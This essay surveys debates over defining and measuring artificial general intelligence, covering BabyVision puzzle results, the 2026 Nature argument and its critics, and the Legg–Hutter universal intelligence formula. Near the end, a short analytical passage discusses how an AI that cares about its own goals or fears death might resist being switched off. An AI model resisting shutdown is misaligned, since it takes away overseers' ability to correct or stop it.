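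In animal research, a species may fail a test because of its eyes, limbs or lack of self-control rather than because it cannot understand the problem. A dolphin has to pick things up with its mouth, for example, so researchers cannot give it the same tool-using task as a chimpanzee. They redesign the task to test the same understanding through a different body. People who test machines could adapt their tasks in this way more often.

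If crows count as generally intelligent, a system can be generally intelligent without behaving anything like an adult human. But few people would be satisfied with a test that a crow could pass, because they want to know whether machines can do what people do. "General" doesn't have to mean "human-level". A crow has some generality at a low level, and a child has much more. A machine could likewise be general well before it reached an adult's level.

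### BabyVision

A standard based on children can be harder for machines to meet than one based on adults, as vision tests showed in early 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture puzzles that need little language or knowledge. In one, the solver has to follow tangled coloured lines from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to find which of three bins each line reaches. Others involve counting stacked blocks, matching an object to its shadow or finding the way through a maze.

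Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, attempted every puzzle and got 94.1% right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. It did worst on some of the simplest-looking puzzles. When counting blocks, some of them hidden behind others, it was right 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes.

The children took a shorter test of 20 puzzles in a 45-minute lesson. There were 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average 3-year-old. Gemini beat the 3-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the 6-year-olds.

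In Chen and colleagues' study, the best model did better than the 3-year-olds, who must have found many of the puzzles difficult. The results therefore don't quite support their statement that models fail on tasks that "even 3-year-olds, can solve effortlessly". The comparison with 6-year-olds is more striking but still rough, because all the children came from one school and the test had only 20 puzzles. A model that could solve half of all such puzzles might easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on 20 of them.

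The gap with adults then shrank very quickly. Later in 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published scores for newer models on the full set, in the model card Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. These models could write and run programs in the Python language while they worked:

| Tested on all 388 puzzles | Could run Python? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | No | 94.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 90.5% |
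| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | No | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 14.2% |

Part of the improvement may come from Python programs, which can enlarge a corner of the picture or follow a line pixel by pixel. A model may therefore get the right answer without seeing the tangle as a child does. This doesn't matter for a test of ability, as long as the method also works on pictures outside the test. Training on similar puzzles may have helped too. Chen and colleagues made 1,400 for that purpose, and any developer could make more. Moonshot AI does not compare the newer models with children, so it isn't known whether they would now beat the 6-year-olds on the shorter test.

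### Proving theorems and losing the line

In January 2026, a model could do well on university-level questions but lose track of a line that a 6-year-old could follow. Failing a task that most small children manage does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence, though many people would take it as proof. Lev Pontryagin, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, lost his sight at 14 and could not have done any BabyVision puzzle by looking at it.

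Pontryagin could, however, have followed the lines with his fingers if someone had made them out of string. Testers could similarly separate a problem with the senses from a problem with understanding, much as animal researchers do, by giving the model the same maze as a written list of junctions and the paths between them. If the model then found the way out, its difficulty was with seeing. Failing again would be much more worrying, because route-finding matters for many tasks that involve no pictures.

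Chen and colleagues suspect that the models lose the exact shapes when they turn a picture into words. They also tested image generators, which can draw the answer instead of describing it. The best one solved only 18.3% of a similar set of puzzles, and none of the mazes. These were different models, scored differently, but the result suggests that turning pictures into words was not the only problem.

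Proving even very hard theorems is not sufficient for general intelligence either, because a machine that proves them can lack other abilities that mathematically talented people almost always have.

It is less clear how many childish mistakes a system can make and still count as general. One kind of failure looks like a disability, but dozens of unrelated ones would suggest that the system has learned many separate skills and lacks something that connects them. A fixed list of children's tasks is a poor test because developers can train for it, and BabyVision went from very hard to nearly solved within a year. Legg's second phase, in which a team hunts for new failures, would work better, especially if the team included people who spend their days with small children. If each repaired model soon failed at something else that a 6-year-old finds easy, that would suggest that the repairs fixed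 only specific failures. If the team searched for two months and found nothing, that would be much better evidence of general intelligence than a high score on puzzles that everyone had already seen.

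## The case that general intelligence need not be human-like

In early 2026 the best models could still lose track of a line that a 6-year-old could follow. That February, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that language models were nevertheless generally intelligent (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). They think many of the usual objections are based on AI lacking traits that human minds happen to have but intelligence does not require.

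### From behaviour to intelligence

They begin with a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They reason from clear cases because they think any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

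According to Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, they say that general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, because people make mistakes even in their own specialities
- universality, because nobody can do every cognitive task
- similarity to human minds, because the brain is only one way to produce intelligence
- superintelligence, because ordinary people don't have it.

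General intelligence does not require perfection, universality or superintelligence, because ordinary people have it and lack all three. The same argument cannot show that general intelligence need not be human-like, since every person has a human mind. Chen and colleagues therefore need imaginary cases, such as an alien or an oracle, and readers may disagree about those.

They then sort the evidence for intelligence into three tiers:

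| Tier | Evidence | Reached by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but hardly any people reach it either |

The evidence for the lowest tier includes the experiment in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

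1. People have general intelligence.
2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check. We infer their intelligence from how they talk, act and solve problems.
3. Language models now supply the same kinds of evidence, and more of it than we ask of most people.
4. The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion, unless some relevant difference gets in the way.

This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. For example, if a student keeps solving problems she has never seen before, the best explanation is that she understands the subject.

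Several objections claim that models differ from people in some relevant way. Chen and colleagues sometimes reply that a mind could be intelligent without the feature that models are said to lack. At other times they reply only that people have the same fault. This reply is weaker, because people may have much less of it.

### Goals of its own

Language models mostly wait for someone to give them a task, but Chen and colleagues argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy," meaning that a system can be intelligent without having its own goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers only when asked.

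Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, wrote that he would press a student for much more argument than this. He finds it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argues that a general system needs this ability because nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If it can't, a user has to choose which of its abilities to apply, and the generality belongs to that user. The commenter also thinks the oracle is a bad example, because the Greeks believed it had a god's purposes and chose to wait for questions.

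Like the Tong test's demand for self-set tasks, this argument confuses planning, which any general intelligence needs, with having its own motives, which it may not need. Another commenter on Leiter Reports points out that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. He thinks their lack of independent goals is "probably more like a product choice", since companies want their products to be predictable.

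Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, are a better example than the oracle. They will sit for hours without starting anything, yet they answer questions sensibly and can score normally on intelligence tests. Their cases suggest that a mind can keep its intelligence after losing most of its initiative. They don't show that a mind could develop without goals, because these people had goals of their own while they were growing up.

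### A sense of self

The essay also takes up the objection that language models have no sense of self, which could mean several things. One is the ability to add to the story of one's own life, which Henry Molaison lost while remaining intelligent. Another is knowing what one can and cannot do, which is much harder to do without, because a planner who misjudges her own abilities makes bad plans. Testers could measure this knowledge in a model by asking it to predict which problems it will get right, and the model could do well without any feeling of being someone.

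A commenter on Leiter Reports raises a more unusual objection, that there is no definite thing to call intelligent. One could draw the boundary around GPT-5, a single conversation, or all the electrical activity in the data centre, and the commenter thinks that marketers have made the choice for us. With people and dogs, the body sets the boundary. The objection is a good reason for testers to specify exactly what a test covers, including memory and tools, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Once they have done so, the objection doesn't seem to rule out anything else. A company or research team also has unclear boundaries, and it can still be good or bad at solving problems.

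### Slow learning

Children can learn a concept from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year.

That is true of chess, but general intelligence includes the ability to learn new skills. If both masters now take up shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, the slower one may need another ten years to master it. The chess example shows that someone can have a skill without having learned it quickly, which few people would dispute.

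It would be better to separate a model's training from what the model can learn afterwards. Training is extremely inefficient by human standards. Elisa Freschi, also writing on Daily Nous, thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on sheer quantity. Yet Astra, once trained, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than successful human players, though what it learned lasted only for the run. The essay appeared seven months before that result, when its objection was stronger.

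Someone on Leiter Reports would compare a machine only with a person who uses the same amount of energy and space. Otherwise, he says, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. But a cannonball can't fly like a bird because it can't steer or land, and using less gunpowder would not change that.

### False statements

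Models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues respond that people also have false memories, biases and illusions, and often assert them confidently. This shows only that people are fallible too, which is enough to reject perfection as a requirement but not to settle how often, or in what way, a general intelligence may be wrong. One reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are unreliable, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

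OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's PhD dissertation. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong, and then did the same with his birthday. OpenAI puts part of the blame on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If p is the chance that a guess is right, then:

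expected score from guessing = p − k(1 − p)

When a test has no penalty for errors, guessing raises the expected score even on a question about someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above one half. Developers who want high scores on tests that don't penalize errors will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

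So some false statements may come from a habit of guessing, like a student's in a multiple-choice exam, rather than an inability to tell guesses from knowledge. That makes them weaker evidence against intelligence than they seem. They are still bad for users. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned in May that, although hallucinations might be getting rarer, people who trust AI more are less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

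### When the same answer is weaker evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues, in comments on both blogs, against the idea that the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion. He says that a glance is enough to tell that something in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but would not be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make things that look like fruit.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a glance always recognises real fruit but also mistakes wax fruit for real fruit 90% of the time. If one item in 1,000 is wax, an item that looks real has about a 99.9% chance of being real. If half the items are wax, the chance falls to about 53% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45)), although the glance is just as good as before.

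Developers train language models on human writing, partly so that the models will write like people. It is therefore not prejudiced to treat a fluent answer from a model as weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. And if a machine's intelligence need not resemble ours, as Chen and colleagues themselves claim, one of its abilities is a poor guide to the others.

Maudlin goes further and says that no output could ever be enough to show that a machine is intelligent, since a giant look-up table such as Blockhead could produce the same output. That doesn't follow for existing machines, because the best explanation only has to be better than the other plausible ones. Testers can set problems that imitation would not solve. For example, nobody could have put the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem into a table before a model found it, because nobody knew it.

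Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what it is for a machine to be intelligent from how we could tell whether it is. The distinction matters because behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without being intelligence, as smoke is evidence of fire. Feser also accuses Chen and colleagues of begging questions, and at least one of their replies is open to the charge. They answer the complaint that language models have no inner model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. This defines understanding as an ability, which will not convince anyone persuaded by John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the questions. A criterion that tests only ability can leave that dispute open, but then meeting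 it should not count as proof of understanding.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain a model's text by the mechanism known to generate it, without supposing that the model is intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism cannot account for. This condition seems much too strict. Everything a program does comes from its mechanism, so no program could meet it, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the human brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain why the text is a valid proof rather than a plausible mistake. Bergen says of the builders of such systems, "we do not understand why we were successful".

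### Final answers and judgement

A second letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, argues that Chen and colleagues mistake test performance for intelligence. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus explain that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train for them. The resulting models can do badly when conditions differ only slightly. They compare the models to pigeons in a 1964 experiment, which learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly.

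The best evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues comes from a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident even when the material was explicitly uncertain. The researchers take this to show the limits of judging by behaviour. It seems instead to show the limits of judging by final answers, because overconfidence is also behaviour, and a better test could penalise it.

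They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI. The history does not clearly support this, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was mainly about the ability to do work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

Some of their other evidence is already outdated or was weak from the start. They discount the mathematical results of the time as recombinations of known techniques on fairly obscure problems. That description would be hard to apply to Navier–Stokes. They also cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how firms will use AI as well as on what it can do.

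### A grab bag of abilities

In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus disputes parts of Chen and colleagues' argument but objects more to the question they ask. Human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Magnus thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people come to treat intelligence as a single thing. The term "AGI" adds to the confusion because it brings to mind superintelligence and science-fiction robots, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside.

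*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) likewise denies that general intelligence is one unified capacity. It predicts that AI will continue to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that psychologists have a definition of general intelligence, which the debate about AI has largely ignored. But that definition rests on correlations between human abilities, which may not hold in machines.

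Chen and colleagues could answer that health is also a mix of different things, yet doctors can still call someone healthy. That works for clear cases, but the case was not clear in February 2026, when models excelled at olympiad problems and failed at children's puzzles. Magnus's "yes and no" was probably more informative than either answer alone. It also raises the practical question of which human abilities and traits we should want a machine to have.

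### Human intelligence and human psychology

*How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers often confuse human intelligence with human psychology, which includes motives and emotions. It defines an ideal general intelligence without mentioning people, as a system that can solve any problem it recognises as a problem, within the limits of its resources and of what is computable. People may not meet this definition, since we have long recognised war and environmental damage as problems without solving them.

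Oddly, a system that recognised almost no problems would easily meet this definition. Dietrich and colleagues avoid this by considering only systems that recognise at least the problems we do, which reintroduces the comparison with people.

Their case against copying human psychology is a moral one. Even bacteria register stress. A machine with a human-like mind could also feel stress about events it only imagined, which they regard as suffering, and it would probably fear death. They don't claim to know that a machine could be conscious, only that nobody can rule it out. So anyone who builds one needs a good reason, and they reject the four usual ones:

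- Curiosity is a fine reason to climb a mountain, where the climber takes the risk, but a bad reason to have a baby or get a dog.
- Wanting company in the universe is about our own needs, not the machine's.
- Wanting a worker for unpleasant jobs amounts to wanting a slave.
- Wanting to learn how our minds work gets things backwards, because we would need to know that already in order to copy them.

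People often have children for reasons no better than these, and we rarely call it wrong if the children go on to have good lives. The argument therefore depends on how the machines would live. Dietrich and colleagues are pessimistic about this because of the history of slavery and how people treat animals. Their argument also isn't an objection to intelligence itself, so it doesn't rule out building a machine that can solve problems without human fears.

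### Traits worth having anyway

Dietrich and colleagues want AI to make up for human weaknesses, such as poor attention and biased reasoning, rather than replicate people. They write the goal as maximising the pair (HI, OI), where HI is human intelligence and OI is any "other intelligence" that helps it, from a notebook to a colleague. For this, they argue, machines should resemble us in one respect, by being team players that are both able and motivated to understand other minds, explain themselves and ask for help.

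Dietrich and colleagues don't sort human traits by purpose, but their discussion suggests something like this:

| Trait | Does general intelligence need it? | Why people might want it or not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent goals | Probably not | They may conflict with what people want |
| Fear of death | No | The system might resist being switched off |
| Capacity to suffer | Probably not | Its owners could wrong it |
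| Knowing when it is stuck | Probably | It can stop before it does damage |
| Asking for help | No | People can correct it in time |
| Understanding other minds | For many tasks | It can cooperate better, or deceive better |
| Caring about others | No | It is less likely to misuse its abilities |

Dietrich and colleagues would dispute part of the table, since they consider teamwork clearly part of the path to AGI and expect any feasible AGI to include people. But a system that never asks for help may be intelligent and still be a bad colleague, and the same objection applies to Morris and colleagues' similar requirement. To ask for help, a system has to notice that it is stuck, which seems to be part of being intelligent, and then admit it, which is a habit that depends on what its training rewarded. A model that guesses birthdays may be failing only at the second step.

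Understanding other minds is harder to classify. On his blog, Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes act on political or economic views that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions misses the real reasons. A commenter there calls this ignorance, not lack of intelligence, and that seems right, since a clever lawyer newly arrived from abroad might make the same mistake. If the model had been told about judges' habits and still couldn't work out what they were leaving unsaid, that would be a failure of intelligence, because predicting people is a large part of what people do.

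Wanting machines that care is hard to reconcile with the warning about suffering. Dietrich and colleagues want a team member to care about its own goals and other people's. But if stress about an imagined future is suffering, a machine that worries whether the project will fail is suffering. Dogs, which they say have the qualities needed for some teamwork, such as search and rescue, don't resolve the conflict, because dogs can suffer too. One solution would be to build a machine that reliably acts for other people's benefit without feeling distress. Nobody knows whether that is possible in a mind as complicated as ours, or how to check whether it has worked.

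A machine that cares about its own goals also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it does not fear death. Dietrich and colleagues accept the off switch as a last resort in a conflict, but find such one-sided control troubling at other times. A machine that cared only about the people it worked with would have less reason to resist, unless it decided that they could not manage without it.

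## Measures of intelligence without a human yardstick

Dietrich and colleagues tried to define general intelligence without mentioning people, but had to mention them to say which problems a system should recognise. Shane Legg now uses people as his standard too, since his "minimal AGI" must do what people can typically do, but years earlier he had helped to write a definition that made no comparison with people.

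### A formula for any agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what the definitions had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins money if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent learns its goal from the rewards, as a dog does in training, so it doesn't need to understand instructions.

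The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
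- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A trillion zeros in a row are simple by this measure because a short program can print them, while a trillion random coin flips are almost certainly complex because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce them.

An agent's score under the formula does not depend on how the agent works. Legg and Hutter accept this even for Blockhead, a machine that looks up its answers in a gigantic table. If it really did well in so many environments, they would not care how.

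### Why simpler environments weigh more

There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, but we consider 10 the intelligent one because its rule is simpler. Giving simple environments more weight makes agents that reason this way score higher on average.

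The unequal weights in universal intelligence also allow some agents to be better than others overall. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that if every possible problem counted equally, no way of learning would beat any other on average, because each method's failures on some problems would cancel its successes on others.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects simplicity, or Occam's razor, as the reason for the weights. The razor may be good advice for choosing between explanations, though it is less obvious that it should also determine how much each ability counts.

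### A toy case with two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 1 and 3 bits long (real programs are much longer). The environments' weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the simple environment | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward in the complex environment | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.4625** | **0.3625** |
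| Ordinary average | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

For A, the sum is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4625. For B, it is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.3625. A has the higher universal intelligence, although B has a higher ordinary average and does far better on the task that looks harder.

With realistic lengths the effect is much stronger. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, a negligible amount. This is why Deep Blue scores very low, below a basic program that remembers which actions have led to reward. That seems right for a machine that can do only one thing. But a conversation or a stranger's kitchen would also take a very long program to describe, so most of what people do also adds almost nothing to the score. An agent that learns well will probably do well in both simple and complex environments, but the score mostly reflects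 the simple ones.

### Why nobody can compute the score

To know K for an environment, one has to be sure that no program shorter than the best one found describes it. Running all the shorter programs to check does not always work, because some will run forever and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. A program that has run for a year might still finish tomorrow. One can therefore find a short description but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest.

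Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, and they compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, but nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If they redefined "random" as "passes our checks", someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. This is a good defence of the formula as an account of what intelligence is, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine is intelligent still needs a test.

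### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the reference machine. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for a very long file, but when weights halve with every added bit, a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

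In the toy case, A scores higher than B only if the first environment has more than twice the weight of the second, which means its program must be more than one bit shorter. If the two program lengths are swapped in another programming language, A scores 0.1625 and B scores 0.5125, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be extreme. For any behaviour that a computer could produce, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. This machine gives a very large weight to a world that gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from that behaviour. Similarly, AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to zero on another.

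Leike and Hutter call these deliberately perverse machines unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That may well be true for sensible languages, but a person still has to decide which languages are sensible. The formula replaces the choice of which humans to use for comparison with a choice of language, which most people are less likely to have an opinion about.

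### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the idea into a test that could be given to an ape, a person, a program or an extraterrestrial. Besides the problem of computing K, they had to deal with infinitely many environments, each with infinitely many turns.

They also found faults that a simple cut-off would not fix. Sampling environments by their weights would give the 16 or so simplest about 95% of the score, so a genius who was careless with trivial problems would do badly. Many of the simplest environments are also useless as tests, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

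Their changes address these problems:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| K cannot be computed | Measure complexity by program length plus the logarithm of running time, up to a fixed number of turns |
| There are infinitely many environments | Use a finite sample |
| The test never ends | Limit the number of turns in each environment |
| Some environments ignore the agent | Require that, at any point, its actions can still affect its rewards |
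| Most of the weight is on trivial problems | Adapt the difficulty to the agent being tested |

They call the result an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and have an estimate, which gets more accurate the longer the test runs. The test also allows for agents that think at very different speeds. Its rewards can take whatever form suits the examinee, such as a banana for an ape.

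An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo shows the promise and the danger of this approach. People had to continue letter series of calculated complexity, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and their scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Other researchers then found that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this to confirm that the letter series measured only part of intelligence. They hoped to measure more of it with environments where an agent has to act as well as predict.

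Legg and Veness (2011) built a simpler working version of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their program generates random environments in a language with eight basic symbols, runs the agent in each, and averages the rewards. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. Each environment is run twice, with rewards and penalties swapped the second time, so an agent that acts at random should score about zero.

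They acknowledged that their choice of language affected what the test favoured. A language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, while a very simple one favours small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. For agents meant to be useful, they thought the best complex reference machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life. They did not build one because it would be much harder. Somebody would also have to decide whose life to simulate, which would bring back much of what the formula had left out.

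### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, attack the human comparison more directly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people are specialists: evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and we seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history. He is good at chess for a human, but ordinary computers now play far better, so the researchers conclude that humans are bad at chess.

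Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen, but that counts against human generality only if "general" means "able to do nearly everything", which it rarely does. A general store doesn't stock everything, but it still differs from a shop that sells only hats. Carlsen also learned to talk, read and find his way around, while a chess program can only play chess. If losing to a specialist made something narrow, nothing finite could be general, and the word would be useless.

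Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that humans cannot do. Like Chollet, they would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect it to work through specialisation, with separate systems for tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

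This definition has an advantage over a list of skills, because a system doesn't have to know everything in advance. As a replacement for AGI, it has two weaknesses. People are still the standard, and a stricter one than before, since no person can learn to beat the best humans at every task and so nobody would meet the definition. It also covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. Learning speed alone cannot settle a comparison either. If one system learns Finnish in a day and welding in a month, and another does the reverse, someone still has to decide how much each skill matters.

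Goldfeder and colleagues also require a good definition to be feasible, and they fault universal intelligence because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. This criticism seems misplaced, because Legg and Hutter offer a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better objection when they say that nobody can directly measure where a system falls on that scale.

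### General relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI* explains why such comparisons require a choice of weights. It argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The simplest proof takes a system that is good at one task and bad at another. The system counts as general if it meets only the first task, but not if it meets only the second.

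The example is trivial, but its point is sound and also applies to universal intelligence. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) reflect one view of how often each environment comes up, and the reference machine determines that view.

The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being general, but its proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and succeeds on 99%. Replacing slightly more than 4% of the tasks with ones it always fails would disqualify it, but replacing less than 4% could not. An arbitrarily small change could therefore disqualify only a system that barely passes.

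No computable procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it is AGI. Testers can still estimate a program's success rate from 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, which is all that examiners can do with people.

A comparison with humans is still possible. Under the paper's rules, a system can be called "general relative to the tasks that adults do, in roughly the proportions they do them", provided that someone lists the tasks. The paper criticizes claims of "human-level" intelligence because people usually make them without such a list.

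### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence runs along a single line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. Equally reasonable formulas for scoring minds would rank them differently. They also ask why humans should be at the line's midpoint. Apes presumably have some general intelligence, and a dolphin might rate ours poorly if it judged us by our ability to echolocate.

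Chilson and Schwitzgebel divide intelligence into "familiar" and "strange" by how closely it resembles our own. Strange intelligence will make mistakes that seem strange to us. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways invisible to people and cause a program to misidentify what it shows. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but later work found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

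One bizarre error proves little. How much a set of errors matters depends on how often they spoil real work, and optical illusions seldom do. The most practical point, which comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, is that AI may never pass through a stage of being much like us. Someone who waits for a humanlike machine as a warning of something more powerful might wait too long.

Some comparisons are still meaningful if we reject the single line. In the toy case, A and B change places when the weights change, so there is no definite answer to which is more intelligent. But a third agent that scored 0.95 in both environments would beat them both whatever the weights. We can rank two systems without a formula when one is at least as good as the other at everything and better at something. Current AI systems and people can't be ranked this way, since each can do things the other can't.

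### The artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett, who understands intelligence as adaptation, defines AGI as an artificial scientist. This definition is appealing because scientists investigate what nobody yet understands, so a system could not meet it just by repeating what it had learned from people.

How strict this definition is depends on what "scientist" means. If it means a professional researcher, most adults would fail, and the definition has the same fault as Hassabis's Einstein Test, though to a lesser degree. If it means anyone who forms a guess, tests it and changes their mind, then a toddler stacking blocks qualifies, and GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. The second reading is closer to what people mean by general intelligence, though it doesn't specify how wide a range of things the scientist must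 be able to investigate.

### What people are still needed for

The strongest reason to check measures of intelligence against people is that people are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. A new measure has to agree with something we already believe, or we have no reason to trust it. Legg and Hutter built theirs from definitions of human intelligence and defended its weights with a question from human IQ tests. They admitted they did not know how well a person would score, and wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well. If a program that could do nothing useful outscored every human, most of us would decide the measure was wrong, as Wang's rule about normal people recommends.

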